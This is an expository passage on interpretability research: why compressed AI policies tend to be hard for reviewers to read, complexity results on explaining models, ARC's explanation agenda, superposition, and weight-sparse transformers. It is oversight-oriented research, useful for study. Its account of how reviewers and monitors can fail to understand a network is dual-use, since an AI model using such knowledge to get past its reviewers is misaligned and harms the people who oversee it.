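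Trials with British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers found no consistent benefit from explanations of these rules. Many of the adults already played well, and the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils. The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns capturing nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few players would notice.

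The main comparison involved 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test, split into two groups of 29. Everyone answered 15 questions, practised on nine more with the correct moves shown, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During practice, one group also received explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules.

The explanations made no difference for positions that a player could win in one move. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). For wins in three moves, the groups started level, but the one with explanations got worse (p = 0.005), even though the explanations were correct.

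Another 30 online participants described their strategies for six moves each, mostly ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. For wins in one move, they had chosen correctly in 16 of the 17 cases where they gave a good description, and in 12 of the 35 where they didn't. For wins in three moves, nobody gave a good description, but people had still chosen the right move in half of the 58 cases, so they could sometimes play a strategy they couldn't explain.

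Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One limits how complex a set of rules can be before people fail to learn it. They assume that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules, and they count the sets of a given size. In their Island Game calculation, each rule uses one of 4 templates and three concepts, each chosen from 2 basic ones. This gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32^n possible sets of n rules. Judging by their written answers, online participants appeared to manage two rules and a small group of university students four, which correspond to about a thousand and a million possible sets. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives 34 billion possible sets.

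The other bound concerns the effort of applying the rules, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of. An explanation shouldn't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. This fits the result for wins in one move, where the explanation amounts to "make the move that wins".

The trial supports the finding of harm more strongly than it supports these formulas, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from answers in the same experiment, and only one type of question exceeded those limits. People who learn part of a long rule and apply it confidently may do worse than those who think for themselves, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the harm. The result does mean that reading a complete and correct account of a policy can make a reviewer understand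 it less well.

### The order of parts and the length of explanations

The same strategy may be easier to learn if people learn its parts first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. Participants who learned to merge before learning to sort understood the material better than those who learned to sort first. Some then discovered for themselves that they could sort by dividing the problem into smaller ones. A hierarchy like Shapiro's allows this kind of teaching because a reader can learn what a double attack is before meeting it in a larger rule, whereas an unstructured tree has no such parts to learn first.

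Language models could write explanations for far more policies than human experts have time for. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations help people. A program learned a strategy for finding a broken component in an electrical circuit, which was to choose the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the components that might still be broken. Language models then turned the program's rules into explanations for beginners. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received these explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits and for two similar problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

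The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems. Among the 56 people who had done best at the start, those with the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The experts had written briefly about the main rule for choosing a test, while the models' explanations were longer and more elaborate.

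The researchers had also asked language models to grade explanations. The models graded the new system's explanations higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier trials, and marked the templates down for lacking context and depth. Yet the new explanations didn't help people choose better tests. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better, but language models' grades can't replace checking whether reviewers make better decisions after reading the explanations.

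## The argument that a compact plan must be opaque

Whatever makes a plan small may also make it unreadable. The argument for this draws on planning theory, computer chess and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. It has five steps:

1. The full contingent plan does not fit in memory.
2. A representation that does fit must exploit regularities in the plan.
3. Compression keeps regularities for the bits they save, whether or not people have concepts for them.
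4. To review a plan, people need regularities that they can recognise.
5. So a plan compressed enough to store will tend to be opaque, meaning that its reviewers can't read it.

A single plan that is both compact and readable would refute the claim that compact plans must be opaque, but it would hardly affect the weaker claim that they "tend to" be opaque.

### How well the steps hold

The argument's first step holds for most tasks with more than a few sensors and steps, but not for all. Engineers could store the full collision-avoidance table and the exact solution for two masses on springs, and compressed them only to fit cheap or outdated hardware. The argument doesn't apply when there is enough memory for the full plan, though that plan may still be far too long to read.

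The second step follows from the counting argument, since short descriptions can cover only a tiny share of all policies. But the regularity that makes a policy compressible may lie in how the policy came about, not in what it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to explain neural networks. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is enough to reproduce the whole network. A reader could understand every line of that program without knowing what AlphaZero would play in a given position, so the network's shortest description may be readable but useless for review.

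The third step is true in a weaker sense than it first appears. Engineers rarely look for the fewest possible bits. They usually fix the size of a network and train it to make fewer errors, which favours whatever regularities reduce the errors most. This process neither rewards nor penalises human concepts as such, and these concepts often save bits. For example, the two words "double attack" cover a great many chess positions. A compact result can therefore be hard or easy to read. For the same endgame, Shapiro got small trees that he rated poor for human readers, while Gaines got a small structure that he found comprehensible.

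As for the fourth step, a program can check some properties of a network without recognising anything, as Reluplex did. Human reviewers do need familiar regularities, but when they find one, they still have to establish that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, warns that an explanation can be intuitive and fit everything observed from outside without matching the network's computation. It also raises the problem of how much confidence an explanation deserves when several account for the same behaviour.

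### Parity and the choice of vocabulary

Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and it acts if an odd number of them read 1. Computer scientists call this function parity. A hall lamp with a switch at every door can work the same way, so that flipping any one switch turns the lamp on or off.

A compact plan need not be opaque. The parity rule "act if the number of ones is odd" is just as short for 100 sensors as for 20, and anyone who can count can follow it and predict what the robot will do. A decision tree that tests one sensor at a time, however, needs 2^n leaves to represent this rule for n sensors. If a path skipped a sensor, changing that sensor's reading would change the correct action but not the leaf, so the tree would be wrong in one of the two cases. Every path therefore has to test all n sensors, and each leaf covers just one combination of readings. The tree has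 1,048,576 leaves for 20 sensors and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100.

Parity looks complicated only when the language for describing it is restricted. A binary decision diagram, like those of Boniol and colleagues, has no term for "odd", but it stays small because its branches can merge. The branches only need to distinguish an odd count so far from an even one, so the diagram needs one question about the first sensor and two about each of the others. For 20 sensors, that makes 39 questions, compared with about a million leaves in a decision tree. One sentence is enough to describe the rule to a reader who can count.

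However, the comparison can become meaningless if new terms can be defined freely. If "zig" means "any situation in which this network acts", then every policy can be written as "act if zig". A fair measure of length has to include the definition of any term the reader doesn't already know, as with Shapiro's chess features.

A count supports the weaker claim that compact plans tend to be opaque. A network with a million four-byte weights takes up 32 million bits, while a page of 2,000 characters holds 16,000 bits at eight bits per character. The weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, but at most 2^16,000 policies can have an exact one-page description in any language fixed beforehand. Many settings produce the same behaviour, for example because swapping two units in a layer changes nothing. Unless this duplication is almost total, most of the policies that fit in the file have no exact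 description of one page, or even of 300 pages.

This count covers arbitrary weights, which training doesn't produce. An approximate description is also often enough for reviewers. The count is a reason to expect a large network to be opaque by default, but it can't show how opaque any particular trained network is.

### More compact languages, fewer quick answers

Compactness also makes review harder for a program. In knowledge compilation, a computer takes a long time to translate a set of logical rules into a form from which it can answer many questions quickly. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compared more than a dozen such forms, which they call languages. They ranked the languages by succinctness and worked out which of eight kinds of question a program can answer quickly from each. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the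 size of the representation.

For a policy with yes-or-no sensors that either acts or doesn't, the eight questions are:

- Does it ever act?
- Does it always act?
- Does it act whenever certain sensors have certain readings?
- When it acts, does at least one of several given readings always occur?
- In how many situations does it act?
- Which situations are they?
- Do two policies always agree?
- Does one policy act whenever another does?

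One language is at least as succinct as another if we can rewrite anything from the second in the first with at most a polynomial increase in length. Here are six of the languages, from the most succinct to the least:

| Language | Form | Questions with quick answers |
|---|---|---|
| NNF | Any diagram of "and" and "or" over sensor readings | 0 |
| DNNF | The same, but parts joined by "and" never share a sensor | 3 |
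| d-DNNF | The same as DNNF, but parts joined by "or" are never true together | 6 |
| FBDD | A chart of yes-or-no questions, with none repeated on any path | 6 |
| Ordered FBDD | The same chart, with the questions in one fixed order | 8 |
| MODS | A list of every situation in which the policy acts | 8 |

The restrictions help because they let a program work on the parts of a policy separately. Take the policy "act if (A or B) and (C or D)". The two parts share no sensor, so if each can be true, both can be true at once. A program can therefore find out whether the policy ever acts by checking each part alone. This doesn't work for "A and not A", because each part can be true but not both at once. If the alternatives joined by "or" never overlap, the program can also count the situations in each and add them up, after allowing for any sensors an alternative leaves out.

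The trade-off is not strict. A chart of yes-or-no questions is less succinct than d-DNNF, but it is not known to allow quick answers to any more of the eight questions about a policy. No one yet knows whether either language allows a quick test of agreement between two policies. The ranking also compares languages across all possible policies, and a particular policy may have a form that is both compact and quick to query. The 39-question chart for parity tests the sensors in a fixed order, so a program can quickly answer all eight questions from it, while the full list for the same policy has 524,288 entries.

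Other policies have a compact description, but no compact description that lets a program quickly answer even the fourth question in the list. This follows from a classical result, cited by Darwiche and Marquis, that no method of compilation can turn every logical formula into a form that is only polynomially larger and allows quick answers to that question. Like Jonsson and colleagues' result on universal plans, it assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This is about the strongest evidence that a compact plan must be opaque, but it concerns how long a program takes to answer, not whether a person can understand the plan.

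A plan that a program can query quickly isn't necessarily readable. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages meant for fast computation, and they note that the most powerful languages of the second kind are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. Conversely, people often write rules in conjunctive normal form, a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which can be met in several ways, but a program can quickly answer only two of the eight questions from that form.

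### The difficulty of explaining one decision

A reviewer may only want to know why a policy acted as it did in one situation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions about decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks. All the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. For trees, the paper uses free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which are more general.

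One of their questions is whether, given a model, an input and a number k, changing at most k of the input's bits can change the model's decision.

In a tree or chart, a program can find the fewest answers that must change to alter the decision by working from the bottom up. It marks each end point 0 if the decision there differs from the current one, and infinity if it is the same. It then marks each question with the smaller of two numbers: the mark on the branch the input follows, or the mark on the other branch plus one. The mark at the top is the minimum change. No path repeats a question, so the program never counts the same change twice, and it visits each question only once.

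In a linear model, sorting the facts by their effect on the sum is enough to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose a delivery robot sets off if a weighted sum is at least 0. The sum starts at −3 and gains 4 if the order is urgent, 3 if the battery is full, and 1 if the lift is working. It loses 2 if the corridor is crowded. Now suppose the order is urgent, the battery is full, the lift works and the corridor is clear, so the sum is 5. Changing these facts would lower it by 4, 3, 1 and 2 respectively. If the order were not urgent, the sum would be 1 and the robot would still go. If the battery were also not full, the sum would be −2 and the robot would stay. At least two facts must therefore change to keep the robot from setting off.

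In a ReLU network, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. That would prove that NP equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and few experts expect the two to be equal. Trying every combination is impractical for large inputs. With 100 inputs and up to ten changes, there are about 19 trillion combinations.

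Barceló and colleagues prove this using vertex cover, the problem of posting as few guards as possible at the junctions of a building so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. A simple network shows the connection. It has one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a guard and 0 if not. For each corridor, a unit computes relu(1 − u − v), where u and v are the inputs for the junctions at its ends. The result is 1 if the corridor has no guard and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "safe" if these units add up to 0. If the building starts with no guards, the minimum change from "unsafe" to "safe" is the smallest number of guards needed. A fast method for finding minimum changes in networks would therefore solve vertex cover quickly too.

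Anyone who learns that each unit stands for a corridor can understand this network, yet a computer may take impractically long to find its minimum change. Computational difficulty is therefore at best a rough measure of opacity, and Barceló and colleagues say they don't offer it as the definitive notion of interpretability.

Their other questions concern sufficient reasons, which are parts of the input that settle the decision whatever the rest may be. If a journal rejects every paper that is over ten pages long and set in a font smaller than 11 points, those two facts are a sufficient reason for a rejection. Barceló and colleagues also ask how many inputs lead to "yes" once some of the bits are fixed. Their results are as follows:

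| Question | Trees and charts | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many inputs give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry other than "fast" means that no fast method exists if P and NP differ. Networks are never easier to explain than the other models, which fits the common belief that they are harder to interpret. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for ordinary decision trees. Exact counting is as hard for linear models as for networks, though a fast method can closely approximate the count for a linear model. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, minimum changes are also harder to find in deeper networks, for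 example in a network with 36 layers than in one with 6.

These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. They also cover only single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis to questions about a model's behaviour over all inputs, for the same three classes, and finds that the two kinds of question often differ sharply in difficulty. A reviewer who can quickly get explanations of single decisions therefore can't assume that questions about the whole policy will be as easy to answer.

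Some other hardness results depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, and researchers used it to derive exact lower bounds on the time that many other problems need. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that takes less time than any such exponential on large enough problems and also counts the solutions. A theorem that relies on the hypothesis to show that explaining a model takes exponential time therefore no longer establishes that conclusion.

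The results of Barceló and colleagues and of Darwiche and Marquis rest on P ≠ NP and related assumptions, which remain open, rather than on that hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI's algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which still grows faster than any polynomial. For a million variables, dividing by √log n reduces the exponent by a factor of only about 4. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even this speedup is absent for any input a computer could store, because the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

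The Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than running it would.

### When a small tree is close enough

Reviewers might accept a readable plan that agrees with the network almost all the time. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a small decision tree can provide one. They fix a yes-or-no policy and a set of simple tests that the tree may use. The error of a tree is the probability that it disagrees with the policy in a situation drawn at random from some distribution, and its size is its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. They prove that there are only three cases, and illustrate them with a disk. Suppose a robot acts if it is within one metre of a beacon:

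- **No tree works.** If the tests can compare only the robot's east–west position with a constant, no tree can distinguish the beacon itself from a point two metres north of it. If the robot spends half its time at each, every tree is wrong at least half the time.
- **Trees work, but no limit on their depth does.** If each test can use any straight line, then for any distribution and any permitted error there is a good enough tree. But the more the robot's positions crowd around the edge of the disk, the more lines the tree may need to follow the curve. No formula based on the permitted error alone can limit the depth for all distributions.
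- **A fixed depth is always enough.** Suppose the robot is never between 1 and 1.1 metres from the beacon. A regular octagon drawn around the disk has its corners at 1.082 metres, so it fits inside this gap. Eight tests, one for each side, reproduce the policy without error. If the gap is only one centimetre wide, 23 tests are enough.

Bressan and colleagues prove that no cases lie between the last two if the set of tests has a finite VC dimension, which limits the number of ways the tests can divide up a set of points. If any function of the permitted error limits the depth, then some constant depth is enough for every error and every distribution. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a limit still means that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/error.

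The proof assumes that for every distribution over situations, some tree of depth d agrees with the policy at least 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. By the minimax theorem of game theory, any finite sample of situations then has a random mixture of such trees in which at least 60% of the trees are right in each situation. A majority vote among a fixed number of trees drawn from this mixture gives the right action throughout the sample. To turn the vote into a single tree, we attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The depth is at most d times the number of trees, and neither number depends on the permitted error. A large enough sample makes the tree accurate for the whole distribution too.

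The constant depth may still be far too large for a reader. Real sensors have finitely many possible readings, so if the tests can tell all the readings apart, a tree of some fixed depth reproduces the policy exactly. For parity over 20 sensors, that depth is 20 and the tree has about a million leaves. The theorem also allows a different tree for each distribution, so a tree that describes a robot well in one building may describe it badly in another, even if a different tree of the same depth would describe it well there.

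Vocabulary matters as much here as it did for parity, because whether a policy has a small readable approximation depends on the available concepts as well as on the policy. If the tests include "is the robot within one metre of the beacon?", that single question reproduces the disk policy, which then falls into the third case.

### Does every surprising network have an explanation?

Researchers at ARC suspect that networks are less inscrutable than they look. They start from a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, and this is also very unlikely to happen by chance, so something in the network's structure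 should explain it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate produces a different output for each input. The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a circuit that behaved randomly each would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The chance that none does is therefore about

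(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 5 there are 1,024 inputs, each with a 1 in 32 chance, and the chance that all of them miss is around one in 100 trillion. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation of at most polynomial length, but for 99% of random circuits it accepts none. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits without the property. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim which would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. A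 follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), proves that the conjecture and a plausible extra assumption together imply arbitrarily stronger versions of the conjecture. Refuting one of those versions would therefore refute either the conjecture or the assumption.

The conjecture remains unproved, and ARC thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a striking pattern might not be much of a coincidence. Ordinary ReLU networks don't qualify, because these outputs become more alike with every layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from each unit's output fixes this. They think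 the conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, and that if it is false, this suggests inscrutable circuits can be common and probably exist inside AI models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on networks with random weights, which contain no learned policy. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide feedforward networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the network, calculating the mean, variance and similar statistics of each layer's outputs from those of the layer before. For systems with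 real structure, ARC concedes that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a researcher who had left ARC, gives reasons to doubt that the approach can work for trained networks. Some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If an explanation may assume such facts, it might also assume that "the model behaves well when asked", which is what a reviewer would want explained. In a 2026 reply, ARC separates facts about the data from facts about computation. It would assume simple facts about the data and explain everything else. In chess, for example, the explanation should predict from the network's weights how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning against a particular opponent. This goal is clearer than the earlier one, but nobody has yet shown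 that it is achievable for a trained network of any complexity.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations for neural networks is practical, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, he writes, the only way to predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple mathematics problems is to run it.

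Even if both bets succeed, people may not be able to read the result. ARC doesn't look for explanations that humans can understand, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be that clear. It wants programs to use the explanations to estimate how often a model will fail badly. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for an explanation of roughly a trillion numbers, which would take a person about 32,000 years to read at one number per second.

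## Why trained networks are hard to read, and what it costs to make them readable

Many of the units in a trained network, called neurons, respond to several features that seem to have nothing in common. A feature is a property of the situation, such as "the lift is jammed". This overlap makes it hard to read a network one neuron at a time, which is the natural way to start. If every neuron stood for a single feature, a reader could write down what each one means and then follow the weights from neuron to neuron.

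### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small ReLU networks and artificial data.

Suppose the office robot must track three rare events (a fire alarm, a spill and a jammed lift) using only two neurons. Each event has its own pair of numbers, which the network adds to the two neurons' values when the event occurs. The pairs are (1, 0) for the alarm, (−0.5, 0.87) for the spill and (−0.5, −0.87) for the lift. Drawn as arrows, they point 120 degrees apart.

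To read an event back, the network multiplies the two neurons' values by that event's pair, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only the alarm is on, the neurons hold 1 and 0. The reading for the alarm is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for the spill is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

| What is happening | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for alarm, spill, lift |
|---|---|---|---|
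| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Alarm | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Spill | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Jammed lift | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Alarm and spill | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly unless two or more events coincide, in which case they disturb each other's readings. Researchers call this interference. If each event occurs 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 of every 10,000 moments. The squared errors of the three readings then add up to 0.00015, averaged over all moments. If the robot gave the alarm and the spill a neuron each and ignored the lift, the average would be 0.01, or 66 times as much. But if each event occurred half the time, sharing would give a larger error than ignoring the lift, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

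Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch in training. A network with five features and two neurons kept only the two most important features when all five were often present, but stored more than two when the features were rare. The ReLU is essential here because without it, the alarm alone would produce readings of −0.5 for the other two events. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition compresses more than a linear model could, but that the interference "requires nonlinear filtering".

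Neuron 1 has no single meaning. At −0.5 it could indicate a spill or a jammed lift, and a reader needs neuron 2 to tell which. At 0, either none of the three events is happening or all three are. Sharing neurons also means that each event affects all three readings, but only three of these nine connections are useful. The other six are side effects called interference weights, and in a large network a reader can't easily tell them from the useful connections.

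Two neurons have room for only a few directions. With n neurons, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A large network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference, by giving each feature its own direction. If trained networks do this, their features share neurons, which makes the networks compact but also hard to read.

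A neuron can have several meanings for other reasons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three. The simplest is that features may be at right angles but not line up with the neurons. Suppose the robot stores only two events, the alarm as (0.7, 0.7) and the spill as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both events, even though the features don't interfere and the network hasn't compressed anything.

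### Training with most weights at zero

One way to discourage sharing is to allow each neuron very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

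They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in another it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% each time. The program removed nodes, which are neurons and other points where a layer reads or writes a number, by freezing them at their average values.

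When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test by removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer contains an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text. The head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next. A reader who understands these steps can predict what the circuit will do with a new string.

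Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and uses two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability, although nobody had read the dense models' circuits.

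These examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task, which is a problem for a reviewer looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

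Making a network of fixed size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both readability and prediction. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, and keeping larger models readable remains unsolved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

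The researchers tried to apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with simple functions that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

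### The cost in bytes and in computation

A file for a sparse network has to record where the nonzero weights are as well as their values. Take 10 million nonzero weights among 10 billion possible positions. The number of ways to choose the positions is (10^10 choose 10^7), and its logarithm gives the bits needed to record the choice:

log2 (10^10 choose 10^7) ≈ 10^7 × (log2 1,000 + log2 e) ≈ 10^7 × (9.97 + 1.44).

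That is about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight. With 16 bits for the value, each weight takes 27.4 bits, and the whole file takes about 34 megabytes. A dense network of 17 million 16-bit weights is the same size, while one that filled all 10 billion positions would need 20 gigabytes. Extra positions add little to the file because the bits needed per weight grow only with the logarithm of the number of positions. Going from 10 billion positions to 100 billion adds 3.3 bits per weight, or about 4 megabytes.

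The extra computation is a much bigger drawback. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Current AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which weights scattered among zeros don't form. The H100, a common chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and only about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones.

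These figures allow a very rough comparison of file sizes. Suppose that running the sparse network takes as much computation as if all 10 billion weights were nonzero. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, a dense network of similar ability would then have between 10 million and 100 million weights and take up 20 to 200 megabytes. The sparse file is 34 megabytes, which is within that range. Nobody has measured this directly, and the answer may differ for other tasks. But it suggests that a more readable network need not take much more storage, if any, as long as the extra computation is acceptable.

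### Checking the readable networks

A network with small circuits for 20 tasks could still be unreadable on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule might be "inside a quotation, after a verb such as *shouted*".

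To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and switching it on everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule could not apply to more than half of the text, since a rule that covered everything would pass trivially. The strictest version of the test required a weight to pass reliably over ten further samples of text. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

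| Network | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest version of the test. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. Most of the apparent successes for Pythia-70m disappeared on new data, which is a reason to distrust explanations that haven't been tested that way.

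The small circuits may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't do the same calculation as the full network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues, then presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues had already conceded that the circuits do not fully pass one test of faithfulness. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, the circuit should still work when those nodes take the values they had on some other text. This is much harder than working with those nodes frozen at their averages, because frozen nodes can't disturb the circuit. The circuits may therefore be a more reliable guide to how a network could do the task than to how this network does it.

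*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions with no interference weights. This removes one source of error, because a reader does not have to decide which connections are side effects.

### Choosing the shortest explanation

Retraining every network with 100 times the resources is not feasible, so researchers also try to undo the sharing in existing networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the numbers from one layer of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list, and to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt numbers and the use of many features at once.

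The preference for few features comes from the idea of description length, by which the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us record the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. In the robot example, the best code that records each neuron separately takes about 0.38 bits per moment, while a code that records the three events takes 0.24 bits. The second code also needs the list of arrows, which is six numbers, or 96 bits at 16 bits each, but it saves enough to make up for that after about 700 moments. Description length therefore ranks the alarm, the spill and the lift above the two neurons, even if the person doing the calculation has never heard of these events. Autoencoders only approximate this, because their penalty for active features is a rough substitute for counting bits.

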